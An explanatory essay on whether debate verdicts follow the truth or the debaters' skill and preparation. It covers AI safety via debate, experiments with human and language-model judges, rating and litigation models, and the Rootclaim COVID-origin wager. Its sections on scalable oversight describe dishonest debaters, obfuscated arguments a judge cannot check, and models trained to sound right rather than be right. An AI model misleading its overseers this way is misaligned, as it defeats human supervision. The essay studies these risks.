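# Do debate verdicts follow the truth or the debaters' skill and preparation?

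## What it means for a debate verdict to follow the truth

In a debate, two advocates try to win by arguing for opposing answers to a question that the judge cannot settle alone, and the judge picks one of them. Common-law courts try cases this way, schools and universities hold debates as competitions, and since 2018 some AI researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In all these settings, someone outside the debate has to decide what they can infer from the result about the question itself. They may be able to infer very little, because the winner may have been right or may just have been quicker, better read, or lucky to get a favorable judge.

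People tend to confuse three questions: whether the right side won a particular debate, whether the right side usually wins debates of that kind, and how much one verdict should change the beliefs of an observer who doesn't already know the answer.

Truth-tracking is the tendency of debate verdicts to favour the side that is factually right. It is a property of the whole arrangement of debaters, rules, judges and questions, not of a single verdict. The outcome of one debate is almost no evidence about the method, since even a judge who flips a coin gets half of all two-sided questions right. Measuring truth-tracking therefore takes many debates for which the correct answers are known.

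How far one verdict should move an observer depends on that rate and on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose the right side wins 84% of debates, whichever side that is. The likelihood ratio is then 84/16, which means a win for one side is about five times more probable if that side is right than if it is wrong. An observer who began at even odds should move to 84%. An observer who began by giving the winning side a 10% chance should move to about 37%, and can still reasonably think the winner was probably wrong. The 84% comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, who ran an experiment with human debaters at New York University. It is an average, so it is the wrong number to use if the observer knows that one side in this particular debate did ten times the research.

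### The parts of a verdict

Five things go into a verdict: the facts, each side's preparation, each side's skill, the format and the judge.

The facts affect a verdict through what they let each side say. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may show the judge a single pixel. One player truthfully points out the cat's green eye. The other has to call it something else, such as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The honest player has the easier job because the rest of the picture is consistent with her claim. The truth advantage is the gain in a debater's chance of winning that comes only from holding the correct side.

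Preparation is the research, rehearsal and command of the evidence that a side brings to one debate. Skill is the general ability to win whichever side one argues, like that of a trial lawyer who does well for guilty and innocent clients alike. An audience can easily confuse the two. Peter Miller, a programmer, argued for a natural origin of COVID-19 in a $100,000 wager against Rootclaim, a project that applies formal probability to disputed questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he had a ten-slide presentation ready whenever someone challenged one of his points. Miller had, by his own account, no debating experience. In a debate on a new topic, he would still have had his memory and quickness, but not the slides. A preparation gap is the difference in preparation between the two sides, and a skill gap is the difference in skill.

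A debate's format, or set of rules, can greatly affect the verdict. In another game from the 2018 paper, two programs, one honest and one lying, argue over which handwritten digit an image shows. They take turns revealing a total of four pixels to a judge, which is a small image classifier. The images stayed the same while the rules varied. The honest program won 59.7% of games when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 85.2% when the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. Under the looser rule, the honest program won 68.4% of games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first.

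The verdict also depends on the judge's knowledge, prior beliefs and patience. In the New York experiment, the two best judges decided all 36 of their debates correctly, though choosing them after seeing the results somewhat overstates their skill. In a quarter of the debates that other judges got wrong, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other properly.

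These problems also arise outside games and experiments. Michael and colleagues list the standard complaints about adversarial courts: advocates differ in skill, American prosecutors have more money than defenders and better access to forensic laboratories and the crime scene, and a side that keeps its evidence secret until the trial can win because its opponent is unprepared.

Nobody can tell from one win how much each part contributed. Saar Wilf, the entrepreneur who founded Rootclaim and lost to Miller, thought Miller was such an extraordinary debater that his performance could have outweighed the evidence. Even if Wilf is right about that, Miller could still be right about the virus. Separating the parts takes many debates in which one part varies and the others stay constant, and a model that adds the parts up on a common scale.

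### Three bodies of evidence

The Rootclaim debate was unusually serious for a private debate. In each of its three sessions, each side argued for an hour and a half, and three hours of questions followed. Both judges had scientific training, both sides had agreed to them, and both sides had real money at stake. But nobody can check where the virus came from, so nobody can say whether the verdict was right. Even if they could, one debate would not show how often verdicts are correct. The debate is useful as a detailed example of how preparation, format and judging work on a factual question that people really disagree about.

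It also shows that "updating on a debate" can mean updating on the arguments or only on the result. Astral Codex Ten's author went from 50-50 to 90-10 in favour of a natural origin after following the arguments, which he could weigh for himself. Someone who hears only that Miller won has much less to go on and must rely on the likelihood ratio of the win alone.

Competitive debating tournaments produce thousands of verdicts, far more than Rootclaim, and the organisers usually assign the sides. This makes the verdicts useful for studying skill and for testing whether a format favours one side. But most motions are about what a government or a person ought to do, so there is no known answer to check these verdicts against either. Tournament judges may also partly reward debaters for covering every argument, which is a little different from being right. Irving and colleagues point out that competitive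 debaters lose credit for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, whereas a debater in the format they propose needs to find only one flaw.

When experimenters choose questions with known answers, they can count how often the verdict is correct. Michael and colleagues took reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters and gave each debate one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. Using questions with known answers made the task artificial. Judges had no stake in what happened in an obscure story, and in 91% of these sessions the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. The researchers note that they did not test political or ethical questions, or judges with strong opinions. The origin of COVID-19 is close to the opposite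 case, so the 84% figure can't be applied directly to the Rootclaim verdict.

### The 2018 proposal

Most of these experiments come from a proposal for training AI. Models are often trained by rewarding the answers people prefer, but this fails when a task is too hard for people to tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed using a second AI system to help people judge. The two systems play a zero-sum game in which both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then reads the exchange and names the winner. In self-play training, a model debates copies of itself, and the winning copy gets the reward. Over many debates, the model should get better at both arguing and catching bad arguments.

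Their running example is a choice of holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objections to a point the judge can settle, without the judge ever seeing a full list of each destination's merits, which might be endless. If both sides have chosen their best moves, that line represents the whole tree of arguments they could have had.

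Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge can't count them but can test any single number. One debater states the total and how it divides between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the dispute is about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a billion takes about thirty steps. The 2018 paper shows more generally that a judge who can do only quick checks (polynomial-time computations) can use a debate between perfect players to decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. With a single answer to check and no opponent to attack it, the same judge can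 decide only problems in NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach such a limit. Whether real debates favor the truth depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, two debaters who have each found their best strategy should both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the primes example it holds by construction, because a false total requires at least one false part and the judge can check the last step. It is not guaranteed for ordinary arguments, and Irving and colleagues treat it as something to test in each setting. The claim also requires debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides meets this requirement, at least during training.

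In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. In most later experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, because if both debaters agreed on the truth, there would be nothing to measure. These experiments therefore test whether a judge can spot an assigned liar, which is somewhat different from testing whether training would produce honest debaters.

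*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. Other researchers use "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by who decides. In the kind of debate that descends from the 2018 paper, the participants argue and a separate judge decides.

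### What the experiments measure

The basic measure is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compute it from debates between two copies of the same language model. Because the copies are equally skilled, a difference in skill cannot explain why the correct side wins. To compare the skill of two different models, they have the models debate twice, swapping answers in between, and average the two win rates to cancel any advantage from having the easier side. Unlike judge accuracy, this average can be calculated without knowing which answer is correct, so a tournament can rank debaters very well without showing whether its judges find the truth.

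A judge's accuracy after a debate also needs to be compared with its accuracy beforehand. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, the model GPT-5.2 judged 84.85% of questions correctly before reading debates and 90.4% afterwards. The final figure is higher than the 84% from New York, but the debates accounted for less than six points of it.

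Debate experiments therefore usually create an information gap, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, when no AI system could out-argue a person, so that debaters who knew more than the judge could stand in for debaters who reasoned better. In the science-fiction experiments, the debaters may quote from the story, and the software marks genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them. The judge sees little else of the text; human debates in New York revealed 3.5% of the story on average. This works well as an experiment, but it covers only a narrow kind of ignorance, because debaters can quote a missing fact much more easily than they can give the judge the ability to follow a proof. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics,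 logic and general knowledge where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model.

Finally, an experiment needs a comparison, which is usually consultancy. The judge hears and can question a single advocate, with no opponent. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Experimenters also keep the amount of argument equal. Khan and colleagues, for example, allow a consultant 300 words a turn and each debater 150. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy is then roughly what the opponent contributes. In New York, human judges scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to present.

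Consultancy is also meant as an exaggerated version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of this, with the dishonesty deliberately added.

Ordinary consultancy is a rather weak baseline because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is not hard to improve on. In *open* consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats this as the cleaner baseline because nobody forces the adviser to say false things. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is a tougher test still. The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues found that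 debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task they tried, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

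## A model of how facts, skill and preparation combine

To adjust an average such as New York's 84% for a debate in which one side is better prepared, an observer must measure the facts and the debaters' strength in the same unit. Chess's Elo ratings provide one. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the expected odds between two players depend only on the difference between their ratings. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means about 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning.

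Khan and colleagues rate language models as debaters on this scale, but they give each model two ratings, one for arguing for the correct answer and one for arguing for the wrong answer. The correct side's chance of winning depends on how far its correct-answer rating exceeds its opponent's wrong-answer rating. Part of that gap comes from holding the correct answer, and the rest comes from being the better debater. Writing the parts separately gives

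P(right side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(m + d)/400))

where m is the truth advantage and d is the right side's lead in skill and preparation, which is negative if that side is behind. In Khan and colleagues' experiment every debater could read the same story, so d was mostly skill. Preparation can go on the same scale through its effect on the odds. If a debater who used to split her debates evenly with a rival wins 64% of them after a week in the archives, the week was worth 100 points.

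Suppose m is 100. If the two sides are equally strong, the right side wins 64% of the time. If the right side is 200 points weaker, the sum is −100 and its chance falls to 36%. If it is 200 points stronger, its chance is 85%. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the facts here multiply the right side's odds by 1.78, and a 200-point deficit divides them by 3.16.

The value of m depends on the question, the judge and the format, and a change in format can outweigh a 100-point advantage. In the 2018 digit game under the looser rule, moving second instead of first was worth 127 points to the honest program.

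The model also simplifies by giving each debater a single number. Khan and colleagues assume that a debater performs equally well on all questions, but a virologist would probably beat a trial lawyer in a debate about virology and lose one about law. For a single debate, d therefore has to mean the lead on that particular question.

### How much one win is worth

An observer who wants to learn from a verdict doesn't know which side is right, so the calculation has to run backwards. Say that the winner was s points stronger than the loser. If the winner is right, the truth advantage was on the winner's side, and the chance of this result was 1/(1 + 10^(−(m + s)/400)). If the winner is wrong, the loser had the truth advantage, and the chance was 1/(1 + 10^((m − s)/400)). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the win:

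Likelihood ratio = (1 + 10^((m − s)/400)) / (1 + 10^(−(m + s)/400))

With m at 100, the results are as follows.

| Winner's lead in points | Chance of winning if right | Chance of winning if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the win, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +400 | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| +200 | 85% | 64% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 1.78 | 64% |
| −200 | 36% | 15% | 2.38 | 70% |
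| −400 | 15% | 5% | 2.84 | 74% |

An upset is stronger evidence than an expected win because a much stronger debater usually wins whether right or wrong, while a weaker debater seldom wins when wrong. But however outmatched the winner was, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10^(m/200). Here that limit is 3.16, which would raise an observer's probability that the winner is right from 50% to 76%.

At the other end, the ratio falls toward 1 as the winner's lead grows, but it never drops below 1 as long as m is positive. So a losing side's complaint that its opponent was a brilliant debater is a reason to give the verdict less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

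Information about the debaters matters more when the truth advantage is large. If equal debaters had produced the 84%, the truth advantage m would be about 288 points. A win by a debater 200 points stronger than their opponent would then have a ratio of 2.5, and a win by a debater 200 points weaker would have a ratio of 11.

When two judges hear the same debate and choose the same side, both may be responding to the same slip of the tongue or the same unanswered point. The observer therefore can't multiply the ratios as if the verdicts were independent, which would give 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16, for two votes for an equally matched winner. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, the economists Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) model luck in a trial in two ways. In one version, each side's spending fixes the evidence it presents, and the only unknown is what the judge believed beforehand. A second judge with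 a separately formed opinion would then be a new observation. In the other version, each side may or may not find a useful piece of evidence, and if it fails to find one, every judge sees the same gap in its case.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the shared luck matters. Suppose the right side performs better in 67.5% of debates, and each judge separately sides with the better performance 90% of the time. Each judge is then correct 64% of the time, as before. Both judges choose the right side in 55% of debates and the wrong side in 27%, so a unanimous verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.04. An observer who starts at even odds should then be 67% confident in a unanimous verdict, compared with 64% for one judge's verdict and 76% if two independent judges agree. An observer would usually learn more from a second debate between new debaters than from a second judge of the first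 debate.

### Effort in a lawsuit

Economists who study litigation arrived at almost the same formula by a different route. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed that success in a lawsuit depends on the defendant's true degree of fault and on the effort each side puts in. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the function as

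P = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning, and F, between 0 and 1, is the defendant's degree of fault. The plaintiff's effort is x, the defendant's is y, and the exponent α sets how much effort counts. The plaintiff's odds of winning, P/(1 − P), are F/(1 − F) multiplied by (x/y)^α, so the facts and the efforts multiply, as they do in the rating model. An F of 0.64 corresponds to a truth advantage of 100 points for a plaintiff who is in the right. Working twice as hard as the opponent is worth 120 points if α is 1 and 60 points if α is one half.

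When both sides make the same effort, x and y cancel and P equals F, whether they each spend ten hours or ten thousand. Hirshleifer and Osborne define justice as a match between the plaintiff's success and the defendant's fault, which equal effort achieves. But this is a less demanding goal than getting the right answer. On a yes-or-no question with F at 0.64, the right side still loses 36% of the time even with equal effort.

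Unequal effort moves the result away from F by an amount that depends on α. To reach an even result when F is 0.64, the wrong side must work 1.78 times as hard as the right side if α is 1, and 3.16 times as hard if α is one half. Hirshleifer and Osborne find that whether a legal system achieves justice in their sense depends on how decisive effort is relative to true fault.

The cancellation comes from the choice of function, so it isn't a discovery about debates. Chen (2018), in *Essays on Civil Litigation and Contest Theory*, lists it among the assumptions of a more general model, in which both litigants' chances stay the same if they change their efforts in the same proportion.

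Skaperdas and Vaidya offer a reason to expect a function of this kind. They imagine a judge who combines prior belief with the evidence by Bayes' rule and who perceives the strength of evidence as a ratio between the sides, much as people perceive loudness and brightness. The judge's odds are then the prior odds multiplied by the advantage that truth gives in producing evidence and by the two sides' relative spending. Money can mislead this judge, who doesn't consider what the evidence cost. A judge who knew that one side had outspent the other ten to one could discount that side's evidence, and spending would then matter less.

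Skaperdas and Vaidya normally assume that the right side gets better evidence for the same money, but they acknowledge exceptions. People made ill by asbestos, for example, have trouble proving that asbestos was the cause. In the rating model, m could be close to zero or even negative in such a case. If m were negative, a win would be evidence that the winner was wrong.

Osório and Luppi raise a different objection to the standard function, in which enough effort makes victory almost certain. They argue that even infinite effort may not win a case if the arguments are weak. In their model, some share of each side's argument is solid, and the opponent can turn the rest to its own use. If the right side's argument is 90% solid and the wrong side's is 60% solid, the right side wins 65% of the time when both make equal effort. Its chance falls to a minimum of 40% if the wrong side's effort is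 overwhelmingly larger, and rises to a maximum of 90% if its own is.

The two formulas give similar answers when the sides are close, but they differ in lopsided debates. In the rating model, a win by an overwhelmingly stronger side is almost no evidence that it is right. Under Osório and Luppi's function with these numbers, a side with overwhelming effort wins 90% of the time if it is right and 60% if it is wrong, so its win still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Choosing between the formulas would require data from very uneven contests.

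### When both sides improve

In the rating model, strengthening both sides equally leaves d unchanged, so it can affect the verdict only through m. There are three possibilities.

When both sides improve equally, their gains may cancel out. If m stays at 100 however good the debaters become, the right side wins 64% of evenly matched debates, whether between beginners or experts.

The truth may benefit when both debaters are more skilled, because an expert can find flaws that a beginner would miss, and a false argument should have more of them. If m rises to 200, the right side wins 76% of even debates. The 2018 proposal depends on an effect like this, because self-play training makes both debaters stronger at once.

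Greater skill may instead make the truth less likely to win, because better debaters may also be better at constructing obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate with reasonable effort. If m falls to 50, the right side wins only 57% of even debates, and at zero the verdict carries no information about the facts.

Each of these could happen in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model with uncertain evidence. In its simplest form, a side's chance of winning is one half plus a constant times the difference between the two sides' chances of finding persuasive evidence. With a constant of 0.4, the right side wins 54% of the time if a little research gives it a 30% chance of finding such evidence and the wrong side a 20% chance. If more research raises those chances to 60% and 50%, the right side still wins 54% of the time. It wins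 70% of the time if the chances rise to 90% and 40%, and 50% of the time if both rise to 90%.

Whether more research helps the correct side depends largely on how much persuasive material exists for the wrong answer. It helps if the wrong side soon runs out of material, but if a patient researcher can find something impressive for either side, more research erases the correct side's initial advantage.

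To tell the three possibilities apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and debaters at several skill levels, with the same judges and format throughout. Pairing equally skilled debaters at each level shows directly whether judge accuracy rises, stays flat or falls as skill increases. The experimenter can also pair unequal debaters, rate each one separately for arguing correct and wrong answers, and check how the gap between those two ratings changes with the debater's overall rating. Khan and colleagues did this and found that the gap grew with skill on their reading task.

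Even a very large tournament can't measure the truth advantage if the correct answers aren't known. Suppose a debater is 100 points better than her opponent. If the truth advantage is also 100, she wins 76% of the debates in which she is right and 50% of those in which she is wrong, for an average of 63%. If there is no truth advantage, she wins 64%. The organisers would get nearly the same ranking either way. If they had debaters argue each question from both sides, they could find out whether one answer wins more often, but not whether it wins because it is true.

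The experiment also needs roughly 760 independent debates at each of the two skill levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 57% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The judges have to be the same at both levels. If better debaters get better judges, as they might in the late rounds of a tournament, accuracy could rise with the debaters' skill even if their skill had no effect on it.

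### Preparation as a result of being right

In real disputes, the facts help determine who prepares well, although the rating model treats preparation as separate from the facts. De Mot and Miceli (2014), in *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages*, point out that true evidence is usually easier to produce than false evidence. A forger has to work to make a document look real, which a genuine one already does, and witnesses find it easier to keep their testimony consistent when it's true.

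De Mot and Miceli let each side choose its effort in a model equivalent to Hirshleifer and Osborne's with α equal to 1. If effort costs both sides the same, they put in the same amount, even when one has a much better case. If being right halves the cost of a side's evidence, that side puts in twice as much effort as its opponent. With F at 0.64 in its favour, its chance of winning then rises from 64% to 78%. Its advantage in rating points is 100 from the judge's direct response to the facts plus 120 from better preparation.

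To make a fair comparison, an analyst might look only at debates where both sides prepared equally. The right side would win 64% of these, and the analyst would put the advantage of being right at 100 points. That estimate would leave out more than half of the advantage, because being right adds another 120 points through its effect on preparation.

An analyst should hold preparation constant to learn whether judges can recognise the truth when both sides are equally prepared, but let it vary to learn how often debates reach the truth when people prepare as they like. The measure of preparation also matters. Two sides may spend the same number of hours on research, and the side that is right may still find better material. Matching the sides on hours keeps that difference in the comparison, while matching them on the quality of their evidence removes it.

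Debaters may also put in more effort when the question is close. In De Mot and Miceli's model with equal costs, each side spends F(1 − F) times the amount at stake, which is 25% when the case is perfectly balanced (F = 0.5) but only 9% when F is 0.9. Heavily prepared debates would therefore tend to be about close questions, where the right side starts with little advantage. A chart of accuracy against preparation could slope downward because hard questions prompt more research, even if the research itself doesn't make verdicts less accurate.

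People may also do their research first and choose a side afterwards. Someone who spends a year on a question and then bets on the answer has probably picked the side that the evidence seemed to favour, so being well prepared is a sign of being right even before the debate begins. Suppose the better-prepared side is right in 70% of such disputes and leads by 200 points, with m still at 100. If it wins, an observer should give it a 76% chance of being right. If the less-prepared side wins, its chance of being right is only about 51%. The upset still changes the observer's estimate more, but that estimate starts at 30%, so the expected winner ends up more credible than the surprise winner. With even prior odds, the expected winner had a 57% chance of being right and the surprise winner had a 70% chance.

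Lawsuits have a version of this problem because the parties decide which disputes reach a judge. Waldfogel's *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* compares two theories of how they decide. If well-informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win, the plaintiffs' win rate moves toward 0% or 100% as fewer cases go to trial. If cases go to trial because the plaintiff happens to be more optimistic than the defendant, the rate moves toward 50%, whatever share of the original claims were winners. The same court could produce either pattern. Chen considers this kind of selection a serious obstacle to using reported cases to determine which success function is correct.

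Experimenters can remove the effect of debaters choosing their own sides by assigning sides at random before anyone starts the research. Evidence for the true side may still be easier to find, but an experimenter can measure that by giving both sides the same amount of time and comparing what they find. Neither step is possible after the fact for a wager like the Rootclaim debate, in which each debater argued for a position he already held. Miller's slides may have made a weak case persuasive, or he may have found so much to put on them because his case was strong.

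## The Rootclaim debate: preparation on each side and the judges' decision

Doctors in Wuhan identified the first cases of COVID-19 in December 2019, and people still disagree about how the virus got there. In the natural-origin account, also called zoonosis, people caught it from an animal, most likely one sold at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. In the laboratory account, it escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where scientists collected and studied bat coronaviruses. Before the debate, Rootclaim put the probability of an accidental leak at 89%, according to the blog post *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, and Saar Wilf was offering to bet $100,000 on conclusions like this one.

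The fullest account of what followed is *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He watched all the sessions and corresponded with both men. He also held the stakes in escrow for a fee of $1,000 and ended up agreeing with the winner, so his impressions of who did well call for some caution.

### The wager

Wilf modelled his challenge on the prize that the magician James Randi offered to anyone who could show paranormal powers in a laboratory. No laboratory test can settle where a virus came from, so the two sides agree on two judges instead. Under Rootclaim's current published terms, each judge decides alone. The winner takes the pool if the judges agree, and the sides split it if they don't. Rootclaim wants to show that its probabilistic method beats ordinary human reasoning on the same evidence, so challengers are supposed to share any new evidence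 beforehand.

Peter Miller accepted the challenge in a comment thread on Alexander's blog. He had begun looking into the question a few years earlier, after a relative became interested in the laboratory theory. At first he was neutral or mildly favourable to the theory, but he ended up more than 90% sure that it was false. The $100,000 was a large part of his net worth, whereas Wilf had sold a company to PayPal for $169 million in 2008. In the litigation models described earlier, people put in more effort when more is at stake, and losing the same sum would have hurt Miller far more, although Wilf also had the reputation of his method to lose.

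Miller told Alexander that he expected a smart, unbiased judge to vote for a natural origin with about 80% probability, so his chance of losing both votes was 20% squared, or 4%, if the two votes were uncorrelated. But his biggest fear was that he would choke, perhaps after a sleepless night, which would have lost him both votes. Because that would make the votes correlated, his 80% figure puts the risk of losing both somewhere between 4% and 20%.

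The contestants advertised for judges on the blog's Reddit forum and chose two. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with a doctorate from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. They spent only about 15 of those hours watching and moderating, and the rest checking the debaters' claims and writing their decisions. They could therefore read the sources themselves, unlike the judges in the science-fiction experiments.

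The debate had three sessions, held by video. The first covered epidemiology (where and when the earliest cases appeared) and the second covered the genetics of the virus. The third covered inference (how much each piece of evidence should count) and included the closing arguments. The two sides exchanged slides about ten days before each session. The judges sent written questions, and both sides replied to the judges and to each other two days before the session.

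Miller argued every session alone. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur and an expert on the case for a laboratory leak, replaced Wilf for the genetics session. Both judges decided for Miller, and Rootclaim paid.

### Research, memory, delivery and evidence

The best evidence that Miller was better prepared comes from his opponent, Wilf, who told the judges in his closing argument that Miller had much more knowledge of the subject and had "invested much more time." Wilf also said that Miller might be the more talented researcher and probably knew the question better than anyone in the world. Debaters rarely make such admissions, but this one suited Wilf's argument that Miller's victories on points of detail mattered less than the overall inference. It also gave Wilf a way to explain those losses. It seems safe to conclude that Miller prepared more, but neither side has published a count of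 hours, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Miller had slides ready for every objection, but this is weaker evidence of foresight because he had seen Wilf's slides ten days in advance and may have found some of the objections there. Wilf and Deigin had Miller's slides for the same ten days, yet Alexander does not describe them having similar answers ready.

A person can research a subject for a year and still struggle to recall the details when asked. Miller apparently could recall any study he had read, and he seemed to know the market's layout in three dimensions, down to the drains. At one point the debaters argued about the market's mahjong room, a cramped and badly ventilated place where vendors relaxed. It was at the centre of the map of positive virus samples, which suggested that infected people rather than animals had left the virus there. Miller replied that the samples from the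 room itself were negative. Wilf suggested that the negative sample might have come from a different mahjong table, near a poultry stall, and that a dry table might not hold the virus well anyway. Miller said that the recorded location matched the room. His knowledge of the location was impressive, but it didn't answer Wilf's other objection, and a negative sample from a dry table is weak evidence.

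There is much less evidence about Miller's speaking skill, because he had no earlier debates to compare. Alexander compares his delivery to someone reciting a memorised speech, which could reflect either a talent for speaking or thorough rehearsal. A debate on a new subject might have shown which, but Wilf later offered a rematch on the same subject, and Miller declined it.

Preparation can help a debater present weak evidence smoothly, but it can also help him find better evidence. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander counted roughly one factual mistake by Miller in 15 hours. Miller confused two kinds of laboratory mice and so predicted the wrong mutation, an error he admitted during the debate. This is a sympathetic viewer's count, not an audit, but Miller's critics have repeated the mouse error many times and would presumably have cited a bigger one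 if they had found it.

Miller was the better-prepared debater, but he still lost a point when the facts were against him. The pandemic began in the city with Asia's biggest coronavirus laboratory, which is an awkward coincidence for the natural-origin side. Miller pointed out that Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen also have high-security laboratories, but those did much less work on coronaviruses, and Alexander thought Miller clearly came off worse in this exchange. Miller then tried to limit the damage by arguing that, going by population, about 1.5% of natural coronavirus pandemics should start in Wuhan, or perhaps 5% to 10% because the city is a centre of trade.

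In another exchange, Miller's research may have made the judges' work harder. He argued that the virus develops telltale mutations when scientists grow it by most standard methods, and that the earliest samples from Wuhan lacked them. Deigin objected that the argument rested on Miller's own speculative research. If Deigin was right, the judges had no published finding to check and could only decide whether to trust Miller.

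### Mr Chen and the 92 hospital records

Miller opened the first session with the earliest official cases. The first was a vendor at the market who fell ill on 11 December 2019. The next four were also vendors there, and half of the next 40 had a connection to the market.

Wilf answered that the virus had been circulating before then. A Mr Chen, who had no link to the market, seemed to have fallen ill on 8 December, and a newspaper article suggested 92 suspicious cases going back to November. If so, the market was only a place where an existing epidemic flared up and people noticed it.

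Miller knew about both. He said investigators for the World Health Organization (WHO) had picked out 92 unusual illnesses for further review but concluded that none was COVID. Mr Chen, he said, had gone into hospital on 8 December with a dental problem and caught the virus there on 16 December, and somebody had then recorded the wrong date. Miller added that infections doubled about every 3.5 days, or eight times in four weeks, so a pandemic that began a month earlier would have been about 256 times as large by January. He said the hospital and death figures ruled that out.

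Wilf questioned the source for Mr Chen's dates, an anonymous interview. He argued that even if Mr Chen did fall ill later, nobody had connected him to the market, so somebody outside the market must have been infected earlier still. This doesn't quite follow, because both sides accepted that most infections went undetected, and the person who infected Mr Chen could have been an unnoticed case from the market. Wilf also suggested that the virus might have spread more slowly at first, which would allow an earlier start. Alexander's summary of the exchange includes no answer from Wilf about the 92 records.

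Anyone can check that part, and Alexander later did. The investigators had started with 76,253 records of fever, flu, pneumonia and other respiratory illness from the two months before the official discovery. They narrowed these to 92 that were clinically compatible with COVID, and a panel of outside doctors then rejected all 92. Blood samples from 67 of these patients contained no antibodies to the virus.

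But the investigators also warned that antibodies may fade, that tests made more than a year after an illness can't rule out an infection, and that they could not exclude earlier spread. The results suggest they were right to worry. By then about 4.4% of Wuhan's residents had had COVID, mostly in early 2020, so if the tests were reliable, the chance that 67 residents picked at random would all test negative was only about 5%. Miller was therefore right that the 92 records were no evidence of early cases, but he went too far if he meant that the investigation had shown there were none. Alexander calls the investigation moderately strong evidence against much early spread and says he wouldn't mind if somebody else thought it worth very little.

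Miller won the point about the 92 records with a checkable fact, which he had because he was better prepared. He had followed the records through to the investigators' conclusion, while Wilf relied on a news story about an intermediate step. A better-prepared opponent would have left the 92 cases out or replied with the investigators' warning about late blood tests. The point would then have ended roughly even. Mr Chen's case is less clear, because it depends on how much a judge trusts an interview.

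The same thing happened in the last session, when Wilf brought up Connor Reed, a British man in Wuhan who said he had been ill in November, and a paper that seemed to mention 90 more early cases. Miller said that Reed's story came from a tabloid months after the event and had never appeared in a peer-reviewed paper, and that the paper with the 90 cases had counted ordinary cases in a different way. The laboratory account didn't depend on any of these early cases, since it requires only a few weeks of unnoticed spread. But a judge who has seen one side's examples fail four times may start to doubt its other claims too, including those the opponent never challenged.

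### The chance of a first cluster at the market

In the second exchange, the debaters argued about how likely it was that the first known cluster would be at the market if the virus had escaped from the laboratory.

Miller put the chance at about 1 in 10,000, because roughly one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked as a vendor at the market. He also weighted places by how busy they were, using the locations people registered on the Chinese social network Weibo. The market ranked about 1,600th in the city, which put its chance below 1 in 1,600.

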